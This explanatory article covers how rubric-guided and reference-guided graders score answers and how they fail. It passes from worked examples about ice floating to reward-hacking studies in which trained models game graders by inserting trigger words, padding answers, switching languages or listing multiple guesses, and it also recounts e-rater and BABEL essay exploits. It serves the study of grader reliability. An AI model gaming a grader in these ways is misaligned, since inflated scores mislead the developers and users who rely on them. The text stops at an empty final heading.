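# Keyword matching and reference anchoring in rubric-guided and reference-guided graders

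## How rubric-guided, reference-guided and holistic graders work

Automated grading uses a computer program to score written answers. Schools use it for essays and short answers. AI developers use it to score the output of language models, both to compare finished models and to supply the reward when training new ones. The program is now often an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade a response.

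Graders differ mainly in what they receive alongside the question and the response. A holistic grader receives nothing else and returns one overall judgement. A rubric-guided grader also receives a rubric, a list of written criteria, often with a weight on each. A reference-guided grader also receives a reference answer (or gold answer), which the grader's designers supply as correct.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and sorts them by level of detail. Some produce a single overall mark, some produce a mark for each dimension of quality, and some consist only of yes/no propositions. The yes/no kind, usually called a checklist, dominates current work with language models. A rubric is a standard, not a grader, as the survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026) points out, so the same model can grade the same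 answer with or without one.

A school question makes the differences easier to see: why does ice float on water? Suppose the reference answer is "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water", and the rubric has three criteria:

- 5 points: states that ice is less dense than liquid water
- 3 points: states that water expands as it freezes
- 2 points: states that the molecules of ice form an open lattice (a regular framework with gaps in it)

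### What each grader receives and returns

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built all three kinds of grader for one set of experiments and printed the prompts. The holistic judge's prompt contains little more than the question, the response and an instruction to rate overall quality from 1 to 10, "where 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent", so whatever the judge applies about ice, density or good explanation has to come from its training. The reference-guided judge also receives a reference response, and rates the new response on the same scale by how well it compares with the reference. The rubric-guided judge, in its basic form, gives a yes or a no for each criterion.

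Reference-guided graders differ in how much they rely on the reference. In answer matching, the grade depends on whether the response agrees with the reference, as judged by string rules or a model. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use this method for SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A prompted ChatGPT model receives the reference and the response and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". To make grading easier, the designers included only questions with a single indisputable answer, such as who won a certain award in 2010. This rule would exclude a question like "Why does ice float?" Other graders rely less on the reference. In a judge prompt from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the reference is only extra context for evaluating the entire response.

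These grader types can overlap. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of their rubrics from reference answers, so those rubrics drew on a reference even when the judge was not given it.

### From verdicts to a score

A list of yes/no verdicts is not yet a grade. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum, and the best-known example is HealthBench, a medical benchmark of 5,000 conversations with 48,562 distinct criteria from 262 physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a response should not do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the rule for one conversation as

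$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points on criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the response and 0 if not. The denominator is the most a response could earn. A single score can fall below zero. The benchmark averages over conversations and only then cuts the result off at 0 and 1.

On the ice rubric, an answer that gives the density and the lattice but omits the expansion scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the rubric had a fourth criterion, "blames trapped air or surface tension", worth −4 points, an answer that states the density correctly but also blames trapped air would score (5 − 4)/10, or 0.1.

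Small changes to the formula can have surprisingly large effects. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also give a response the points for each negative criterion it avoids, then divide the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The same answer about density and trapped air then gets 5/14, about 0.36. A blank answer gets 4/14, about 0.29, because it doesn't blame trapped air, whereas under HealthBench's rule it gets 0.

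In any weighted sum, meeting some criteria can make up for missing others. Under an all-must-pass rule, a response passes only if it meets every criterion, so an answer that would score 0.7 in a weighted sum fails. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, use this rule to rank models on questions about office spreadsheets, with about 11 criteria per question. Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked first among 20 model configurations, met all the criteria in 38.3% of attempts. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, calls the same rule "all-or-nothing", and a response there can't pass if the judge finds even one criterion ambiguous. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a method between these two, which sorts the criteria into a few groups, gives credit for a group only when the response meets every criterion in it, and then adds up the credit.

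Instead of adding up weighted item scores, Gunjal and colleagues also gave a judge the whole rubric at once and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. Models trained on that rating did best in their experiments, and the researchers describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. But a single rating doesn't show how much the missing expansion lowered the score. This method is still rubric-guided, though it is easy to confuse with holistic grading in published comparisons because both produce one overall score.

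### Graders in schools and in training

Grading student answers is the oldest use of these graders, and the newer systems for it look much like those that grade language models. *Alice* (2026), a large German benchmark for scoring short answers, tells its graders to pick the rubric level whose criteria the answer meets, and to treat any sample answers as "optional aids for understanding, not strict requirements".

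In training, the grader is called a verifier, whether it is a program or a model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one training stage with three sources of reward: fixed rules, a model that scores against a reference answer, and a model trained on human preferences that scores without a reference. The Qwen team used the second because rules alone reject good answers over their format. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, they used rubric-guided data, and the model being trained also served as the judge.

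In reinforcement learning against a grader, the model writes several responses to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that responses scoring above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. This repeats with a new batch of prompts at each step, and Gunjal and colleagues' runs lasted 300 steps. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that the developers want, and the adjustment depends only on the score. If a list of physics terms outscores an explanation, the model drifts towards writing lists of physics terms, even if nobody intended this and the model has no notion of cheating.

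### Five answers about ice

Here are five answers to the ice question, with names so that they are easy to find again.

- **The close answer.** "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water, since water expands as it freezes and its molecules settle into an open lattice."
- **The reworded answer.** "Water molecules lock into a roomy framework on freezing, and the same kilogram then fills about nine percent more space. A block pushes aside its own weight of liquid before going fully under."
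- **The term list.** "Less dense, expands, freezing, molecules, open lattice."
- **The reversed answer.** "Ice floats because liquid water is less dense than ice: water expands as it melts, and its molecules spread into an open lattice."
- **The three-way answer.** "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water, or because air bubbles trapped in it lift it, or because surface tension holds it up."

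The first two are right and complete. The grades below come from applying the rules by hand to the original three criteria, not from running a model. The rubric and the reference each have two columns, one for a grader that checks meaning and one for a crude grader that looks only at words. Real LLM judges fall somewhere between the two.

| Answer | Rubric, claims checked | Rubric, terms matched | Reference, meaning compared | Reference, words shared | Holistic, physics judged correctly |
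|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1.0 | 1.0 | correct | 10 of 10 | high |
| Reworded | 1.0 | 0 | correct | 2 of 10 | high |
| Term list | 0 | 1.0 | incorrect | 2 of 10 | low |
| Reversed | 0 | 1.0 | incorrect | 10 of 10 | low |
| Three-way | 0.5 | 0.5 | depends on the rule | 10 of 10 | middling |

The term list and the reversed answer get full marks in the second column because of **keyword crediting**, in which the grader gives credit because a response contains a criterion's words, whether or not it makes the required claim. A modern judge will rarely credit something as bare as the term list, but it does credit milder forms. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in the weighted-sum reward. Inserting the name of a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning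 changed it by about one point. Naming only the general topic gained nothing, so the judge was rewarding specific terms.

**Form-only satisfaction** is a different failure, in which the response meets the wording of the criterion but doesn't serve its purpose. None of the five answers does this, but the same work includes an example in which a model trained on a medical rubric told the user to call 911 only after 2,165 characters of other material. That response would still meet a criterion that merely asks for an emergency referral. A better grader would help with keyword crediting, where the grader has misapplied the criterion, but form-only satisfaction requires rewriting the rubric, since the grader may have applied it perfectly.

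The reworded answer shares just two words with the reference, "water" and "liquid", so a grader that goes by resemblance will mark it down. This is **reference anchoring**, in which closeness to the reference answer decides the grade and correct but different answers lose credit. Instructing an LLM judge to rate a response by how well it compares with the reference makes the same error more likely, even though the judge does not count shared words. Rubric-guided graders can also deny credit to a correct answer because of its wording. The grading prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), written for student answers in German, tells the grader to accept synonyms and equivalent technical phrasing but to give no credit for anything the student negates or rejects. It also forbids the grader to fill in unstated claims and settles every doubt against the student. A strict grader could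 therefore decide that "the same kilogram then fills about nine percent more space" does not state that ice is less dense, although the two claims are physically the same, and the score would drop from 1.0 to 0.5.

Telling graders to be generous about such inferences is not a simple fix, because graders sometimes infer too much. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a verifier had wrongly credited a criterion during training. In 17.9% of them, the response never stated the required claim and the verifier had inferred it from context.

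The three-way answer uses **enumeration**, listing several candidate answers in the hope that one matches. A related tactic is **hedging**, answering so vaguely or conditionally that several answers stay open ("it depends on the density, and perhaps on the air inside"). A grader that searches for the reference sentence gives the three-way answer full credit. SimpleQA's rule gives it none, because a rival answer next to the right one makes the response incorrect. The three-criterion rubric gives it 0.5, the same as the first clause alone would get, because no criterion mentions wrong causes. Garre and colleagues penalize extra answers in 39 of their 70 spreadsheet tasks by pairing a criterion that requires every item of a set with another that forbids any item outside it.

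The holistic column looks best only because its heading assumes the judge will notice that the physics is backwards. A holistic judge has no list of terms to match and no reference to anchor on, but it also has nothing to correct it if it finds the reversed answer fluent and misses the error.

### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

A grader gives wrong credit (a false positive) when it passes a response or a single criterion that should have failed, and makes a wrong rejection (a false negative) when it fails one that should have passed. Keyword crediting, form-only satisfaction and credit for hedged or enumerated answers all produce wrong credit. Reference anchoring mostly produces wrong rejections, although it could also produce wrong credit for the reversed answer, which contains every word of the reference.

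Developers usually validate a grader by measuring how often it agrees with people, and agreement can be very high. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the grader on two. In another check, a person gave new answers to 1,000 of the questions. The grader rejected 56 of those answers and was wrong about 15, which is 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the rejections. The harder cases tend to involve the form of an answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, lists correct answers with extra information and approximately correct numbers among the cases on which graders disagreed.

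These checks used ordinary attempts at the questions. Such samples rarely include manipulated responses, which are written or altered to raise the score without improving the answer, so the grader's behaviour on them barely affects the average. If 1,000 student answers about ice include five term lists, a grader that gives all five full marks and makes no other mistake still agrees with the teacher 99.5% of the time. That rate would not hold if the next class learned of this and handed in only term lists.

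A verifier that is fairly accurate on a model's ordinary answers can become much less reliable when a model is trained against it. Mahmoud and colleagues first tested candidate verifiers on a model's ordinary answers, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the standard. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the standard 82.9% of the time, wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. They then trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited from one checkpoint to the next, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The 10.3% and 65% have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable, but the first figure did little to predict the second. Initial agreement was still somewhat informative. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the standard on 92.1% of criteria, and when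 it served as the verifier, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

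## Why explicit criteria and gold answers produce these errors

A rubric or reference answer records some of what makes an answer good, and the grader scores only that part. How much harm this does depends on what is missing and on the rule that turns verdicts into a grade. Much of the harm can be calculated before running an experiment.

The general problem has a formal definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy reward over a set of policies. A policy is a complete way of behaving, which for a language model means its probabilities of giving each possible answer. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

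$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi) > V_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $V$ is the average reward a policy earns. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. If the owner pays only for the attic, a robot that cleans the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the second. If the owner pays for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because the one unpaid room is worth no more than either paid one.

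This is a strict test. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Almost every useful grader is therefore hackable, so some change in policy would raise its score while lowering the true reward, though training may never reach that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, which requires only that a proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. A grader can meet that definition before training and become unreliable during it, as GPT-4o-mini did in the work of Mahmoud and colleagues.

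### Why a weighted sum pays for length

A model can meet a criterion like "states that water expands as it freezes" by adding a sentence. Criteria that penalize errors are much harder to write, because an answer about why ice floats can be wrong in too many ways to list. A teacher might think to penalize answers that attribute floating to trapped air or surface tension, but not to magnetism or the cold air above a pond.

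Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, note that about nine in ten criteria in one widely used training set ask for something to be present. They describe the usual weighted score as a measure of recall, the share of the wanted content that a response contains. It has no counterpart for precision, which they define as the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Take an ice answer with three correct sentences, one for each criterion, and add three irrelevant sentences and three false ones. Recall stays at 1.0, and so does the rubric score. Precision drops from 1 to 3/9. The harmonic mean of the two,

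$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

drops from 1 to 0.5.

So padding is free, and guessing can be profitable. Suppose a model has stated the density and now adds a guess about what happens on freezing. With probability 0.2 the guess is right and earns the 3 points for expansion; otherwise it is false. Suppose also that the rubric has the −4 criterion about air and surface tension, and that this covers one in ten of the false guesses the model might make. The expected change in points is

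$$0.2 \times 3 - 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 4 = 0.28,$$

or 0.028 on the final scale. A sentence that is false four times in five still raises the score. If the penalty covered every false guess, the same sentence would lose 2.6 points on average. More generally, a guess with probability $p$ of earning $w$ points pays when $pw > (1-p)kv$, where $v$ is the size of the penalty and $k$ is the share of possible errors that the rubric's authors thought to list. As $k$ is usually small for open questions, a model gains by writing more as long as some criteria remain unmet.

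A weighted sum also gives each criterion a fixed weight, regardless of how hard it is to meet. On a medical rubric, correctly deciding whether someone needs emergency care may earn the same number of points as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to write. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this effect with its edited clinical answers. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming an item raised it by 7.3. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points, because no criterion prohibited it.

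### Why requiring every criterion fails good answers

An all-must-pass rule prevents this kind of compensation. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities that a model's answer states the density, the expansion and the lattice. Under the weighted sum, the expected score is $0.5p_1 + 0.3p_2 + 0.2p_3$, so raising $p_3$ by 0.1 always adds 0.02. Under all-must-pass, the expected score is $p_1p_2p_3$ if the three are independent, and the same increase adds $0.1 \times p_1p_2$. That is 0.081 for a model that states each of the other two facts 90% of the time, but only 0.005 for a model that usually misses the main point, stating the density 10% of the time and the expansion 50% of the time.

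The trouble is that every criterion now has a veto, including when the judge misapplies it. If the judge wrongly fails each of $n$ criteria with probability $b$, independently, a fully correct answer passes with probability $(1-b)^n$:

| Wrong rejections per criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

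With an equally weighted sum and the same 5% error rate, a good answer would lose only 5% of its score on average. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, point out that no single check looks wrong in the ten-criterion case. They also tested the independence assumption on 12 versions of a rubric for grading security reports. They multiplied together each check's pass rate on correct reports, and the product was within 2 points of the share of those reports that actually passed.

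Some of these rejections happen because the judge accurately applies a bad criterion. When Asgari and colleagues had a model write twelve checks for each of the security tasks, about 4% of correct reports passed, compared with about 96% under six handwritten checks. Nearly every model-written check that failed a correct report called for something the task did not require, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

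With ten criteria and a 5% error rate on each, allowing one failed criterion raises the share of good answers that pass from 60% to 91%. In the experiment, the same change raised the pass rate of correct reports under one model-written rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%. But it also lets through answers with a real flaw. If the judge never gives wrong credit, an answer that truly fails one of the ten criteria always fails when every criterion must pass, but it passes under the relaxed rule whenever the judge gets the other nine right, which happens 63% of the time.

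### When it pays to list several answers

When the grader uses a reference answer, the examinee chooses instead how many answers to give. The table shows the expected score for an examinee who assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three candidate answers and then names the most likely one, the two most likely or all three.

| Grader | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
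| Any match earns full credit | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Contradictory answers earn nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit divided by the number of answers | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Flat credit of 0.6 for a list with the answer in it | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

These all follow from one condition. Let $p_{\max}$ be the examinee's highest belief, $P$ the chance that the list contains the answer, and $g$ the credit for a list that does. Committing earns $p_{\max}$ and listing earns $gP$, so listing pays when

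$$gP > p_{\max}.$$

If the grader divides the credit by the length of the list, $gP$ is the average of the listed beliefs. An average can't exceed its largest member, so listing never has a higher expected score than giving the most likely answer alone. If the partial credit is flat and the list is certain to contain the answer, listing has the higher expected score when the credit exceeds the top belief. Partial credit that is harmless for confident examinees can therefore encourage unsure ones to list.

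The condition also covers graders that are meant to be strict but sometimes overlook the rival answers, with $g$ as the probability that they do. In the example above, a complete list is the better choice only if the grader overlooks the rival answers more than half the time. But on a hard question with ten equally likely candidates, $p_{\max}$ is 0.1, and a full list is better even if the grader misses the contradiction in only 15% of cases. The same condition applies to hedging, with $P$ as the total probability of the answers left open and $g$ as the probability that the grader reads the vague wording as a match. With real graders, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* that vague, multi-answer responses lowered the average score in most tests, but raised individual scores more often on a scale from 0 to 1 than with a correct-or-incorrect verdict.

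### How wrong rejections change a ranking

A benchmark reports the share of responses that the grader passes. Let $a$ be a system's true accuracy, $b$ the grader's wrong-rejection rate and $c$ its wrong-credit rate. A share $a$ of the responses is correct, and the grader passes $1-b$ of those. The remaining $1-a$ is wrong, and the grader passes $c$ of those. So

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-b) + (1-a)c = c + a(1-b-c).$$

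*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) uses this equation to show that the same judge overestimates the accuracy of weak systems and underestimates that of strong ones. With $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0.3$, a system that is right 50% of the time is scored at 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time is scored at 84%. The bias changes sign when the true accuracy is $c/(b+c)$, which is 75% here.

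If both error rates are the same for two systems, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-b-c$. It shrinks, but the better system still comes first provided that $b + c$ is below one. The ranking is in danger when the rates differ between systems. Suppose system A phrases its answers unlike the references and system B phrases them much as the references do:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
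| True accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Correct answers wrongly rejected | 20% | 3% |
| Wrong answers wrongly credited | 5% | 5% |
| Measured accuracy | 65.0% | 71.2% |

System A is 8 points better but scores 6 points worse. The ranking reverses once the grader wrongly rejects more than about 12% of A's correct answers. Incomplete references, as well as wording, can cause these rejections. If a question has two valid answers and the reference contains only one, a strict matcher will reject the other every time a system gives it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) restricted its comparison with human grading to questions with a unique correct answer, and cautions that its results don't extend to other questions.

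Real judges have reversed a ranking in this way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was actually ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 percentage points, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and another 11.5 points behind. The first judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct responses and about 1% of Qwen's. The judges received each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and had no gold answer, so these errors weren't reference anchoring, but they show that a single judge's error rates can differ this much between two systems.

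Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - c}{1-b-c}.$$

Using A's own error rates gives (0.65 − 0.05)/0.75, or the correct 80%. Using B's rates for A gives about 65%, and the false gap grows slightly. In Fiedler's biology test, applying Qwen's error rates to both models widened the first judge's false gap from 12.7 points to 33.0. A correction needs human-graded samples from each system, which are expensive.

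### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

The factor $1-b-c$ also appears in training. A correct response receives an average reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one receives $c$, so the difference between them is $1-b-c$, usually written $J$ (Youden's index). If $b = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$, correct responses average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. In a group that is half right and half wrong, the average reward is 0.45, so correct responses score 0.35 above average. With a perfect grader they would score 0.5 above average, so training still favors correct responses, but the signal is 70% as strong.

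Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where this leads. Let $x$ be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a prompt. In their simplified model of training,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the learning speed and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If wrong credit and wrong rejection add up to less than one, wrong answers die out. If they add up to exactly one, the model drifts, and above one it gets steadily worse. Within the first regime, noise affects the speed of learning and leaves the destination alone. Rad and colleagues flipped rewards at random while training a model to write Python, and accuracy began to fall instead of rise where the theory predicts, at $J = 0$.

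But real training runs end, so slow learning can mean a worse model. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Some models are also more fragile than the theory predicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

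The more serious limit is that the result assumes random errors, meaning that among correct answers, and among wrong ones, the chance of a grading error doesn't depend on what the answer says. Keyword crediting breaks this assumption. Suppose a grader accepts every ice answer that contains "open lattice" and is otherwise perfect. At first 40% of the model's answers are right, and 2% of answers, right or wrong, contain the phrase. Then $b = 0$, $c = 0.02$ and $J = 0.98$, which looks excellent. But an answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while an answer without it gets 0.4 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, $c$ is 1 and $J$ is 0, and the model can't learn anything more because all answers get the same reward.

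In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built graders like this for arithmetic problems. One accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and another any answer containing "python". With a faultless grader the model reached 85.6% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi's account of the study. It levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python". The results differed because the "Certainly" model put the word before a normal solution, whereas the "python" model began writing code and making up its output. To measure this, the researchers average the true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger (how far they score above or below their group under a perfect grader). A common trigger with a negative average leads to collapse, and one with a positive average usually leads to a plateau. Rare triggers that accompany bad answers tend to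 disappear.

Their results also show $J$ failing in the other direction. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English, which put $b$ close to 1 and $J$ close to 0. Random errors at that rate would have left almost nothing to learn from, but the models avoided these rejections by changing the feature that triggered them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A model can learn to avoid systematic wrong rejections if it has another way to express the right answer, but it has no incentive to unlearn behavior that systematically earns wrong credit.

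Even so, training doesn't always amplify the wrong answers that a grader systematically accepts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined software tests that pass some wrong programs, and found no amplification of those programs in any of three model families. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that this is because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so accepting a wrong answer on one prompt makes it likelier on all of them, while rejecting it on one makes it less likely on all. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and kept the number of acceptable wrong answers per problem constant. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share after training averaged 16%,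 though it varied a lot between runs. If this carries over to larger models, a misprint in one reference answer should matter much less than a phrase that raises the judge's score on every question.

### What the training record cannot reveal

A rising reward doesn't settle whether the model is improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier simply accepts or rejects each response. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response. Let $A$ be the share of responses that it accepts and $h$ the share of those that are wrong, so that the share of correct responses is $A(1-h)$. If $A$ rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while $h$ rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the reward improves and correctness falls from 0.54 to 0.49. At any moment, correctness falls while the reward rises if

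$$A\,\dot h > (1-h)\,\dot A > 0$$

where the dots mark rates of change.

Two effects change $h$. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, occurs because wrong answers already in the accepted set contribute to the update, and they contribute more as their share grows. The second, leakage, occurs when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. On the ice question, a model that learns to use the vocabulary of physics might produce more good explanations, but its output of term lists might grow faster. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the share of accepted errors shrinks.

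Their remaining results show that no monitor can detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone, meaning the prompts, responses, rewards and updates. Suppose the same verifier is used in two worlds, and every answer it accepts is correct in one while some are wrong in the other. The record follows the same distribution in both, because correctness affects training only through the verifier. An adjustment based only on the record also can't be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without reducing correct answers, since the correct and wrong answers could swap places without changing the record. The proofs cover monitors with no outside knowledge of correctness, so they don't rule out detection by a second judge or a person who rereads some of the accepted answers.

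## What was seen in automated graders used in schools and admissions tests

Ellis Page developed the first automated essay scoring program in 1966, long before LLM judges. He distinguished the quality a grader is meant to judge, such as good diction, from a measurable stand-in for it, such as the share of words that aren't on a list of common ones. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that commercial scorers still worked in much the same way half a century later.

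One of these scorers is e-rater, owned by ETS, which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. E-rater measures features of an essay such as grammar errors, vocabulary and organization, and combines them in a weighted sum. ETS chooses the weights to match human readers' scores as closely as possible. E-rater isn't strictly a rubric-guided grader, because it receives no written criteria or reference answer. But its features work much like a fixed list of criteria, and a writer who knows them can meet them without writing a good essay.

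### The e-rater challenge of 2001

Before using e-rater on the GRE, ETS invited people to fool it. In the study, *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), 27 writers submitted essays, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. Each writer got two GRE prompts and a description of e-rater that listed some of the cue words it looked for. The researchers asked for two essays per prompt, one that e-rater would score too high and one it would score too low. E-rater and two trained human readers then scored all 63 essays on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6. The readers knew the general aim of the study but not what each writer had intended. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes the study.

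For nine essays the writers made no prediction. The other 54 came out as follows:

| | Written to score too high | Written to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 30 | 24 |
| E-rater erred in the predicted direction | 26 | 10 |
| by 2 points or more | 8 | 3 |
| by 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| by half a point | 6 | 4 |

A half-point gap means little, because the two human readers gave the same score only 52% of the time. Gaps of two points or more are much harder to attribute to chance, and eight of the 30 essays written to score too high had gaps that large. The writers who tried to get scores that were too low did about as well as they would have by guessing.

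The most effective tactic, and the crudest, was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Some writers repeated them unchanged, while others reworded the first sentence, swapped a few key words and reordered the rest. Rambling essays and essays with faulty logic also scored too high if they contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

On these essays, the two readers' scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but only 0.42 and 0.37 with e-rater's. In a later ETS study of ordinary essays, written for GRE prompts that ask for an opinion on an issue, e-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a human reader's, compared with 0.74 between two human readers. ETS had revised e-rater between the two studies, so the comparison isn't exact, but the revisions are unlikely to account for all of the difference. A test on ordinary essays would have given almost no warning of what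 the 27 writers could do.

ETS later added filters that detect repetitive essays and send them to human raters. It began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008 and adopted a rule that the program would only check the human score. If the two scores disagreed, a second person read the essay, and the final score came from the human readers alone.

### BABEL and the filter for gibberish

In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed writing programs at MIT, built a more extreme test with three undergraduates, meeting once a week for only four weeks. Their BABEL Generator takes one to three keywords and produces a nonsense essay with long words and plausible sentence structure. E-rater gave a 6, the top score, to a BABEL essay that includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

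Perelman sent 19 pairs of essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. None of the 38 scored below 4, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of the essays that scored 6 were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman reached that length by generating two essays from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. ETS's research had also found that e-rater tends to overvalue long essays. Three other scoring programs gave BABEL essays high scores too. Pearson, another testing company, refused to let Perelman try its program.

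ETS replied four years later with *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), for which the researchers generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 prompts from three tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version, which also measured coherence and overall grammaticality, lowered many of the scores to 3, which the researchers still considered much too high.

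Their explanation is that e-rater uses the value of each feature without checking whether that value is normal. Every BABEL essay used rarer words than any real essay did, but the scoring formula has no point at which rare words stop counting as good vocabulary.

The same oddity makes the essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's features, and it separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 real ones without error. It flagged fewer than 100 of about 435,000 essays from real tests, and human raters had given almost all of the flagged essays a 1 or judged them unscorable. ETS planned to send flagged essays to a human rater, or to score them 0 where no human was available, as on a practice site.

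Perelman objected that the filter solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run the generator in an exam room. Students can, however, memorize long words and pad their paragraphs, and the filter probably won't detect this. Cahill and colleagues concede part of this. They call BABEL an extreme case and expect essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to identify, but they doubt that such essays would fool e-rater as successfully.

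BABEL's scores also came from e-rater alone. On the real GRE, a person would have read the essay as well. A human reader is a better defense against gibberish than any filter, but a weaker one against mild inflation, depending on how the scores are combined. Under the rule that Wendler and Bridgeman describe, the final score is based on human ratings alone. But by 2020, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores when the two closely agreed. Suppose a person gives an essay 4 and e-rater gives it 4.4 because of some padding. If that counts as close agreement, the student gets 4.2 and keeps half of the gain from padding. A nonsense essay would cause a large disagreement and go to a second reader.

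### Edgenuity, 2020

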